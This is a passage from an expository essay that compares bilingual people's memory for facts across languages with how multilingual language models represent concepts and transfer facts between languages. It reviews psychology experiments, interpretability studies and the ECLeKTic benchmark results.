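Marian and Kaushanskaya (2007) moved from personal memories to general knowledge, questioning 20 native Mandarin speakers who had begun learning English at about 11 and had lived in an English-speaking country for five or six years. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues treat this study as the main evidence that facts show the effect too.

Some questions, such as "name four lakes", had many right answers. Others had two, which people would probably have learned in different languages. Participants asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance could say the Statue of Liberty or the statue of Mao. Those asked where and when Japan launched its first attack in the Second World War could say Pearl Harbor in 1941 or Lugouqiao, a bridge near Beijing, in 1937.

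The remaining questions each had one right answer, such as the capital of Illinois or Sichuan province. To test facts learned in English, the experimenters asked mostly about local Midwestern facts, such as which Chicago train line connects two stations, because participants could have learned better-known American facts in Chinese before they emigrated. At the end, participants said which language they had learned each answer in.

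For the questions with several answers, the proportions were:

| Question | Answer learned in | Asked in the same language | Asked in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many right answers | Mandarin | .76 | .45 |
| Many right answers | English | .41 | .16 |
| Two right answers | Mandarin | .72 | .49 |
| Two right answers | English | .51 | .28 |

These differences are large, but the two-answer scores show only which of two answers people gave. In the Mandarin interviews, .72 of the answers came from Mandarin and .28 from English. In the English interviews, the figures were .49 and .51. Each pair adds up to 1 because every answer counted toward one language or the other, so a participant who said "Pearl Harbor" in English may also have known about Lugouqiao.

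The single-answer questions come closer to testing whether a fact learned in one language is available in the other, and the language of these questions made little difference to accuracy. Marian and Kaushanskaya measured the size of each effect on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that the match between languages explained all the relevant variation in scores. For accuracy, the effect was .80 for questions with many possible answers, .66 for those with two and .04 for those with one, which was not statistically significant. Overall, participants got 73% of the single-answer questions right.

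Participants took longer to retrieve facts in a different language from the one they had learned them in. Facts learned in Mandarin took 3.66 seconds to retrieve in Mandarin and 5.62 in English, although this difference was significant in only one of the two analyses. The effect sizes for speed were .44, .43 and .21, so matching the languages helped somewhat even when there was only one answer to find. Marian and Kaushanskaya suggest that when several answers are available, people use language as an extra marker to choose between them. With a single answer, they have nothing to choose between, which fits the prediction from encoding specificity.

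Some of those two extra seconds probably have nothing to do with memory, because English was everyone's weaker language. The first answers to the "name four" questions allow a rough estimate. Answers learned in Mandarin took 5.03 seconds in Mandarin and 8.84 in English. Answers learned in English took 4.27 seconds in Mandarin and 4.17 in English. Suppose that answering in English costs *c* seconds, that a mismatch costs *m* seconds, and that the two costs simply add up. Then:

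*c* + *m* = 8.84 − 5.03 = 3.81

*c* − *m* = 4.17 − 4.27 = −0.10

This gives about 1.9 seconds for *c* and 2.0 for *m*. The weaker language and the mismatch would each account for about half of the delay on Mandarin answers, but they would cancel out on English answers. That would explain why Marian and Kaushanskaya found a clear effect of matching on speed only for material learned in Mandarin.

The single-answer result is the most useful for a comparison with language models, because engineers usually want to correct or remove one specific answer. But it is a null result from 20 people who answered eight such questions in each language, so the study could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. Participants might also have come across some of the facts in both languages and remembered only one of the occasions. Marian and Kaushanskaya tried to separate the language in which people had learned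 an answer from the culture in which they had learned it, but the two usually matched, which further complicates the result.

### Learning in one language and answering in the other

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by teaching people something new. Marian and Fausey (2006) taught English-Spanish bilinguals material from biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one language or the other. According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, the participants gave more correct answers when the languages of learning and testing matched, but only if they were about equally proficient in both. The proposed reason is that for people with one much stronger language, using the weaker one also takes extra effort, so language is just one of many differences between the two situations and makes a less distinctive cue.

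In *The cost of changing language context*, Adıgüzel, Bilgin and colleagues (2023) divided 137 native Turkish speakers who were learning English into groups that read fictional stories in Turkish or English and recalled them in the same language or the other. People recalled the stories more accurately when the languages matched, whether in Turkish or English. False memories, in which people recalled things the story had not contained, were particularly noticeable among those who read in English and answered in Turkish.

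The advantage of matching did not depend on how good people's English was, which conflicts with Marian and Fausey's result. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list this study among those that found stronger effects in balanced bilinguals, but the study's own summary reports no such dependence. Marian and Kaushanskaya had also found no difference between more and less balanced participants, but their groups differed so little in proficiency that this is weak evidence.

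A matching advantage in this kind of experiment doesn't show that people stored the story in the words of one language. Anyone who reads a story in English and retells it in Turkish has to translate it at some point, and translation can introduce errors. If people stored a single language-free record of the story and translated it imperfectly when they retold it, that would produce a similar result.

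An older experiment gives more direct evidence that people do keep some of the words. Watkins and Peynircioğlu (1983) showed bilinguals mixed lists of Spanish and English words, then asked them to complete fragments of those words and of their translations. A person who had seen "cloud" needed fewer letters to complete "cloud" than "nube", its Spanish translation. Remembering only the meaning should have helped equally with both. However, people were tested on word lists soon after reading them, and they may forget the wording of a fact long before they forget the fact.

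### The cost of a weaker language

People can recall less because they are using their weaker language, which is easy to mistake for an effect of switching languages. Vander Beken and Brysbaert (2017), in *Studying texts in a second language*, gave 195 Dutch-speaking students at Ghent University short texts about the Sun and sea otters. Half of the students read the texts and took the tests in Dutch, and the other half did both in English. Both groups got about 80% of the true/false questions right, but when they had to write down everything they remembered, the Dutch group reproduced 56% of the ideas and the English group 44%.

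In a follow-up, Vander Beken, Woumans and Brysbaert repeated the true/false test 1, 7 or 30 days later and again found that people did equally well in both languages. So the memories formed in English did not seem to fade faster. The 12-point gap in free recall had to come from either the difficulty of writing in English or a weakness in the memories that true/false questions don't detect.

Vander Beken and her colleagues tried to decide between these explanations in *Studying texts in a non-native language* (2020) by adding a group that studied in English and answered in Dutch. If writing in English had been the problem, answering in Dutch should have removed the disadvantage. They concluded that the disadvantage came from studying in English. When they asked short questions instead of asking for a full account, they found no significant disadvantage, though the trend was in the same direction.

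That comparison is complicated because students who switch to Dutch for the test gain the use of their stronger language but lose the match between study and test languages, and these two effects could offset each other. A group that studied in Dutch and answered in English would have helped to separate the effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

More evidence points to the learning stage. Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information*, played short stories to 177 Spanish-English bilinguals, most of whom were probably stronger in English. Participants recalled 57% of the details from English stories and 42% from Spanish ones. They could retell each story in whichever language they liked, so trouble speaking Spanish is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, everyone heard the Spanish story after two English ones, so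 tiredness may have contributed.

*The bilingual L2 advantage in recognition memory* reports that Spanish-English bilinguals recognised words they had studied more accurately in their less fluent language. The proposed explanation is that less familiar words are more distinctive, as rare words are within a language. Proficiency affects how much people take in from a text, how easily they understand a question and how well they express the answer, but whether higher proficiency helps or hurts can depend on the test.

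Even a carefully matched comparison can give mixed results. In *The Influence of Language Congruency on Narrative Recall in Bilingual Individuals*, Foureaux-Lee, Delarazan and Reagh (2025) had 21 native Spanish-English bilinguals listen to stories and retell them in the same or the other language, immediately or a day later. Changing language and waiting a day each impaired recall in Spanish more than recall in English. For English, they report an effect of changing language only when people retold the story immediately.

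### Arithmetic

People may well keep mental arithmetic in the words of one language, because many children learn multiplication tables by reciting them. Saalbach and colleagues (2013) had students in a German-French school programme practise multiplication and subtraction in one language for four days, then tested them in both. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues report that in this study, and in a later one by Volmer and colleagues (2018), students solved problems more slowly and less accurately when the test language differed from the language of instruction.

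For multiplication, the explanation could be that a student has memorised "sieben mal acht ist sechsundfünfzig" as a string of German words. If asked in French, the student would have to translate the question, recite the German line and translate the result back. But Saalbach and colleagues found that students also did worse at subtraction when the language changed, and people more often calculate subtraction than recite it. That suggests number words also matter while people are working something out. The order of those words may be relevant, since 56 is "six-and-fifty" in German and "fifty-six" in French.

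The students could still do the sums in the other language, but more slowly and with more errors. Complete failures, such as being unable to recall in English a multiplication table learned in Argentina, are much more common in anecdotes than in experimental results.

### When a language fails and returns

Brain damage from a stroke or other injury can cause aphasia, the loss or impairment of language. In bilingual patients, both languages are often impaired and recover together, but sometimes only one comes back, or one improves while the other gets worse.

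In 1982 Michel Paradis and colleagues described a French nun working in Morocco who had developed aphasia after a moped accident. On some days she could speak Arabic but hardly any French, and on others the reverse was true. She understood both languages throughout, and could even translate into the language she couldn't speak spontaneously at the time.

If the accident had destroyed her French, she could not have regained it overnight and then lost it again. Paradis therefore argued that such patients still have the language but cannot access it. In his account, every word needs a certain amount of stimulation before a person can use it, and damage can raise that threshold for a whole language. Understanding a word takes less stimulation than producing it, so a patient may understand a language that she cannot speak. David Green (1986) explained the same case as a problem of control. In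 Green's account, a bilingual person's two languages compete during speech, and suppressing one takes mental resources. If an injury reduces those resources, one language can dominate until the balance shifts.

This inference is stronger when the language returns quickly. Overnight recovery allows little time for relearning, but recovery over many months could involve rebuilding what the injury destroyed. When a language never returns, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether it is gone or permanently out of reach. Cases like the nun's are also rare, and doctors write them up because they are striking.

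These cases also show little about how facts are stored. On certain days the nun lost the ability to speak French, which affected her use of words and grammar, but she could still express what she knew in Arabic. Her case shows that a person can lose the use of a language without losing the knowledge she would have expressed in it.

### Forgetting a word by using its translation

People who live abroad often complain that they can't recall words of their first language. Levy, McVeigh and colleagues (2007) proposed that this is partly retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling one thing makes a competing one harder to recall. An English speaker learning Spanish has to suppress "snake" to say "culebra", and doing so repeatedly might make "snake" harder to recall.

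In one study, native English speakers named pictures in Spanish, some pictures many times, and were then tested on the English words with rhymes. For example, they might see "break" and have to produce a rhyming word that starts with "s". This cues "snake" without using the picture or the Spanish word, "culebra". If people still have trouble, "snake" itself must have become less accessible, and the cause can't just be that "culebra" came to mind first.

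Repeatedly naming pictures in Spanish made it harder for people to produce the English names when given a rhyme as a cue. It also made the concepts easier to access, so the impairment seemed limited to the sound of the English words. The impairment was larger in people whose Spanish was much weaker than their English, which would make sense if they had to work harder to suppress English.

Runnqvist and Costa (2012) repeated the experiment with bilinguals of different levels of proficiency and did not find this forgetting. Naming pictures in the second language tended to help people recall the first-language words. Vander Beken and colleagues cite the two papers as opposing views, and it would be unwise to rely on the original effect after a direct replication failed. If the effect is real, it shows that using one language can temporarily make word forms in the other less accessible, but it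 gives no evidence that people lose words or facts.

### Traces of a lost first language

Children adopted from abroad can lose a language far more completely. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) studied girls adopted from China by French-speaking families at an average age of about 13 months. The girls had heard no Chinese for more than 12 years on average and had no conscious memory of it. In a brain scanner, they listened for differences in Chinese tones, the changes of pitch that distinguish words.

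The adopted girls' brain activity resembled that of girls who had spoken Chinese and French all their lives. Both groups used a region in the left temporal lobe that is important for processing speech. French speakers who had never learned Chinese showed activity on the right side instead. The adopted girls seemed to hear the tones as parts of a language, although they couldn't understand any of it.

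An earlier study by Pallier and colleagues (2003) found no such trace in adults who had left Korea for France between the ages of three and eight. Brain scans showed no difference between their responses to Korean and those of French people who had never learned it. These participants listened to whole sentences, while Pierce's had to tell individual tones apart. A surviving sensitivity to sounds may be easier to detect with the narrower task.

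Researchers can also look for hidden traces of a language by teaching it to people again. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the relearning method in the 1880s, when he measured how much time he saved in relearning lists he could no longer recite. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) used it with 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea and knew no Korean, training them to distinguish three Korean consonants that have no counterparts in Dutch. The adoptees learned faster than 29 comparable Dutch people. This was also true of the adoptees who had left Korea at three to five months, before they could have known more than a few words.

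Faster relearning shows that something survived, even if the person would have failed every direct question about it, but what survived may not be the knowledge needed to answer those questions. The adoptees retained a sensitivity to speech sounds, which could have come from early experience shaping how they hear. Nobody has shown that they retained the Korean word for milk, let alone anything that someone told them in Korean.

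## Whether language models represent meaning in a shared form

Psychologists have to infer how bilingual people represent meaning from response times, errors and brain scans. With a language model, researchers can read every hidden state exactly, or replace one and see how the answer changes. Their experiments suggest that multilingual models process text in roughly three stages. The early layers handle the tokens of a particular language. The middle layers represent meaning in a shared space, where the language of the sentence matters much less. The late layers produce words in the language of the answer.

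Suppose someone asks a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the French version, the early layers assemble the word "contraire" (opposite) from several tokens. The middle layers then combine the concepts of smallness and opposite to reach largeness, in much the same way for all three languages. The late layers turn largeness into "large", "grand" or "大".

Most researchers accept roughly this outline. They disagree about the middle stage, which might use English, concepts that belong to no language, or concepts closer to English than to other languages.

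### Reading hidden states as words

A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a grid of learned numbers *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*Uh*)

Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so one can apply this step to a hidden state from the middle of the model and see which token it would produce if processing stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020.

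Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur", so the next token should be "花", the Chinese for flower. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the logit lens gave almost equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

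Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers work with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back, although it looks as if it does. The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that affects the choice of the next token, and they found that much of each middle-layer hidden state pointed in other directions.

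A toy example shows how the logit lens could produce an English word from a hidden state that does not yet encode a language. Suppose a hidden state consists of three numbers, for concept, language and context. In the middle layers, it encodes the concept of a flower but no language, so *h* = (1, 0, 5). If the row of *U* for "flower" is (0.9, −0.4, 0) and the row for "花" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the English token scores 0.9 and the Chinese one 0.6, so the English token ranks first. When a later layer changes the number for language to 1, the scores become 0.5 and 1.4, and the Chinese token ranks first.

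*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports similar behaviour for arithmetic expressions, and for images and audio in models that accept them. In each case, the logit lens shows words of the main training language in the middle layers.

### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

The logit lens only observes. To find out what a hidden state does, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, moved hidden states between prompts, a method called activation patching. One prompt asked the smallest Llama-2 model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the first prompt and put it in the same place in the second, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer:

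| Layer of the copied state | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A state copied from layers 12 to 16 evidently carried the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers could still get "lemon" from the French word earlier in the second prompt. So in this task the model determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel research found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

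The order does not show whether the concept is the same for every input language. The model might have one concept of a book, or it might have a German version and a French version with a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between these, the researchers supposed that the hidden state for a concept *C* in language *ℓ* is a sum of two parts, *z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓ*). The average over *k* languages is then

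*z*(*C*) + [*z*(*ℓ*₁) + … + *z*(*ℓ*ₖ)] / *k*

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language-specific parts. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should be unable to translate the average.

Researchers averaged the hidden states for a word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and inserted the average at the word to be translated. This made the correct Chinese translation more probable than using a single language did. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not have this effect, so the improvement must have come from combining languages. The result held for the other models they tried, including the largest Llama-2 and Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual. Models could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged hidden states.

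This is strong evidence for simple, picturable concepts. The experiment did not include words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no English equivalent. Psychologists also found the most overlap for concrete nouns, so a model's representation of "sobremesa" might depend more on Spanish than its representation of "book" does.

### Shared features of grammar

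Individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, the *v*'s are fixed directions, and the *f*'s give the strength of each feature in this hidden state. Most of the *f*'s are zero. One feature might respond to plural nouns, for example.

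In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. They trained simple classifiers to read grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, from a middle layer. For each property and language, they identified the 32 features that most affected the classifier. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

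The classifiers also depended on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, accuracy for Llama-3 fell to an average of 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. In translation, setting a single feature to a high value often turned a singular into a plural or changed the tense, in several languages. This didn't work for every property, and the values often had to be much higher than any that occur naturally.

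The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders mostly on English text, and a dictionary learned from English is unlikely to include a feature specific to Turkish. They did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct hidden states from other languages well.

### A circuit for opposites

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the question about "small" through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a method related to sparse autoencoders that also estimates how strongly each feature influences later ones. It produces a diagram of the steps that lead to one particular answer.

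In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. On a separate path, features that respond to opening quotation marks and the beginnings of documents in a given language indicated which language the answer should be in. The two paths combined near the end to produce the word. The circuits were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the diagram, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential for all three.

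Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Changing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. If each language had its own procedure for finding opposites, features from an English prompt should not have worked in Chinese.

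However, the synonym features had to be raised to six times their normal strength, and the method cannot show how attention contributes, even though one important step in this circuit seems to depend on it. A single question about one adjective is also weak evidence that the pattern is general. The researchers therefore ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with their French and Chinese translations, and counted how many active features each paragraph shared with its translations. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic also reports in its plain-language account of the work that larger models share more of this circuitry.

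### Is the shared form English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions about meaning in a representation space centred on English. They had four models, each with at least 27 billion parameters, write 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of a word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a boat on a lake in French, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Mandarin is the clearest case because words spelled the same in English can inflate the figures for French, German and Dutch.

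Schut and colleagues' second argument uses steering vectors instead of the logit lens. Subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a steering vector, and adding it while a model writes pushes the text towards love. They built such vectors in several languages, and the English ones worked best, even when the model was reading and writing another language. They argue that if the space were language-neutral, vectors from any language should work about equally well. But a language-neutral space could produce the same result if the models represent English words with less noise because they have seen more English. That explanation fits the finding that averaging a concept's representations across languages improves translation.

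The case against English as the cause comes from models trained without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to 20%. They trained one more on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. For each feature they calculated *p*(*l*), the share of its activity that occurred in language *l*, and from this a score:

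*H* = −Σ *p*(*l*) log *p*(*l*)

After rescaling, a feature active only in German scores 0 and one equally active in every language scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the mix of languages. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6 of 12. Harrasse and colleagues also trained their feature dictionaries on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the problem with the grammar study. Models with only four layers did not show the pattern, so it may appear only in deeper models.

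A shared space can evidently form without English. Models trained mostly on English may still favor it, a possibility Harrasse and colleagues allow for. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for largeness were connected more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Producing a word in another language relied more on extra features for output in that language. They concluded that the representations are multilingual but that English is the default output.

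Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens gave English a large share in the later layers. A second method, which compares each hidden state with those typical of each language, gave English a much smaller share and the language of the task a larger one. A third, the tuned lens, adjusts each layer's hidden state before reading it as words, and it also favoured the language of the task. But its adjustment is trained to predict the final output, so it may erase any sign that the model passed through English, which is why Wendler's group had avoided it.

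Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. They also found that OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, is an exception to the three-stage picture, because the second method could distinguish the languages with confidence in nearly every layer. Hidden states can probably be similar in meaning and still clearly indicate their language.

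*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both the logit lens and patching, and their results agreed. When the output had to be in Russian, Cyrillic characters had a probability of 5 to 10% up to layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. When it had to be in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. This looks like a default towards English that later layers override.

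The evidence best supports the view that models trained mostly on English have concepts biased towards English, and that much of this bias is in the connections from concepts to words. The claim that these models translate a question into English before working on it depends heavily on the logit lens, which can show English even when the hidden state contains only a concept.

### How a second language changes the first

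If languages share a model's middle layers, learning one could alter how the model represents another. Comparing existing models can't show whether this happens, because they differ in too many other ways. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) therefore trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

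They compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, such as red to white or individualism to collectivism. A wedding dress, for instance, might be closer to red in one model and to white in another. Two models trained separately use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, using 3,000 other common English words. If *x*(*w*) is the vector for concept *w*, and *u* is the direction from one end of a scale to the other, the concept's position is the product ⟨*x*(*w*), *u*⟩. The disagreement between models *A* and *B* on that scale is the average over all concepts of

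|⟨*x*ᴬ(*w*), *u*ᴬ⟩ − ⟨*x*ᴮ(*w*), *u*ᴮ⟩|

Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted this ordinary disagreement, so a result of zero would mean that the second language made no difference. They made four comparisons, with these medians over the eight languages:

| English training steps (English-only / bilingual) | Total steps (English-only / bilingual) | English documents | Extra disagreement |
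|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Same | 0.16 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 0.18 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Same | 0.53 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all 32 combinations of language and comparison, although some estimates were very uncertain. It was close to zero in the token embeddings and, on average, largest in the middle layers, where shared meaning would be found according to the three-stage picture. It was already present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps.

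The comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of a second language. In the first two, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only model, and in the other two it saw half as much English. Each difference could explain two of the four results, but neither explains all four. Giving the English-only model extra training on scrambled text would help to test these explanations. The same concept moved towards opposite ends of a scale depending on the second language, which suggests the choice of language matters. But the researchers trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so some of that variation could be chance.

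They also didn't test whether the changes affect what the models write. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (Zeng, Feng and Frank, 2026), small bilingual models did about as well in their first language as matched monolingual models on tests of grammar, word meaning and text prediction. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) found that bilingual models with a billion parameters predicted English text slightly worse than monolingual ones after the same amount of English, with an error about 2.6% higher on average. These broad measures could easily miss a change in whether a model places "wedding dress" closer to "red" or "white".

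### Similar hidden states in separate models

Making hidden states more similar across languages doesn't guarantee that training in one language will help a model more in another. Von Rad and colleagues trained models that differed only in how they divided text into tokens. They measured how often a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other sentence. With tokens better suited to the two languages, English and German reached 90% on this measure at layer 10 of 16 instead of layer 13. Yet training on a second language helped or hurt the prediction of text in the first by almost the same amount with either set of tokens. The better tokens did lead languages to share more of the neurons involved in recalling facts, so the similarity has some bearing on how models store knowledge.

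The clearest demonstration of the limit comes from models that share no weights. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied small models, each trained on separate texts in a single language. They compared the models' hidden states for translated sentences on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. Across 36 language pairs, similarity in the last layer averaged 0.78, but only 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the pairs no longer matched in meaning. Models trained on more text were more alike.

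The hidden states were similar enough to transfer between the models. Zhou and colleagues took a hidden state from the English model while it was completing a sentence about a capital city, rotated it, and put it into the German model while that model was completing a sentence about a different capital. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer.

These two models can't share a record of any capital, because they are separate programs. If an engineer edited the English model's record of France's capital, the German model would still answer "Paris". One multilingual model could also hold two separate records behind similar hidden states, like the toy lookup table with a row for each script in which Holmen's name is written.

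## Whether a fact learned in one language can be used in another

The separate English and German models that Zhou and colleagues studied can both name France's capital, because each was trained on text about it in its own language. A single multilingual model might also learn the fact separately in each language. If it was trained on thousands of English pages and thousands of German pages that mention Paris, we can't tell from correct answers in both languages whether the English pages helped it answer in German.

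A model is consistent if it gives the same answer in two languages. Transfer occurs when learning a fact in one language helps the model answer in the other. Arjun heard the pharmacy's closing time separately in Hindi and in English, so his answers were consistent without any transfer.

### Measuring agreement

A common measure of consistency is RankC, which Qi and colleagues introduced in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). They gave a model the same question in two languages, with the same list of possible answers, and ranked the answers in each language by how probable the model found them. RankC compares the two rankings. As *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets out the formula, P@*j* is the share of answers that the two top-*j* lists have in common. With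 *M* possible answers, the score is

RankC = Σ *w*ⱼ P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*M*−*j*) / Σₖ e^(*M*−*k*)

The weights make agreement at the top of the lists count most. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. In English it ranks Canberra first, Sydney second and Melbourne third, and in Hindi it swaps the first two. The top answers differ, so P@1 is 0, but P@2 and P@3 are both 1. With weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, RankC is about 0.33. A model that wrongly ranked Sydney first in both languages, with the other two in the same order, would score a perfect 1.

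Qi and colleagues measured how consistently models answer the same question in different languages, regardless of whether the answers are right. Consistency was low in every model they tried, and larger models were not noticeably better. Answers agreed more between related languages, but vocabulary overlap predicted agreement better than relatedness did. They therefore suggested that facts may spread between languages mostly through shared word embeddings, and less through deeper, language-independent representations. Their models are now old, but later studies have repeatedly found the connection with vocabulary.

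### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Testing transfer between languages requires facts that a model has read in only one of them. Nobody can search the training text of most commercial models, so *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. For example, the actor Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, had an article in the German Wikipedia but in none of the other 11 languages compared. A model that can name him in Korean has presumably drawn on German text.

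Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 such articles per language, had Google's Gemini write a question about each, and kept 384 questions after human checks. They translated each question into the other 11 languages. ECLeKTic's transfer score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in another language, out of those it answers correctly in the original one. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%, and the small open model Olmo 2 7B 17.2%.

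Trouble with reading the questions explains little of this. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant text along with the question, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing documents about events too recent for the models to know. The closed models used facts from a document in another language about as well as facts from one in the language of the question, but three small open models scored 12 to 18 percentage points lower when the languages differed. So large models can mostly use a fact written in another language when it is in the prompt, but they have more trouble when it is in their weights.

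Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran ECLeKTic on 20 newer models and settings, and also proposed a different way of scoring it. Some of their results, from June 2026, were:

| Model | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 81.7 |
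| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.1 | 48.2 |

The second score was introduced because the first one is lower for models that are unsure. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts in both Korean and French. It does equally well in the two languages, but when it gets the Korean question right, it still gets the French one right only half of the time, so its transfer score is 50%.

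To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues asked every question ten times in each language. They then fitted the line *t* = *ms* to all the questions, where *s* is the share of correct answers to a question in the original language and *t* is the average share in the others. The slope *m*, multiplied by 100, is the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score. A model with a score of 80 does about 80% as well in the other languages as in the original one. By this measure, GPT-OSS 120B differs from the 20B version mainly in having more knowledge, and is hardly better at using it across languages.

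The researchers who describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled may be too harsh. When they simply split the models by knowledge cutoff date, the older ones had a median HAT score of 65 and the newer ones 75. But five of the 12 newer entries were two Gemini models at different settings, so the difference is only weak evidence of progress.

Neither score shows whether the model read the fact in only one language. Goldman and colleagues say they assume it did, since a topic with no Wikipedia article in a language probably gets little attention in that language. But the fact could still appear on other pages, and the questions have been public since 2025. Some questions are also easy to guess. One asks which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, and anyone who recognises Bremerhaven as a German city can answer without having learned anything about AFN.

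### Names in another script

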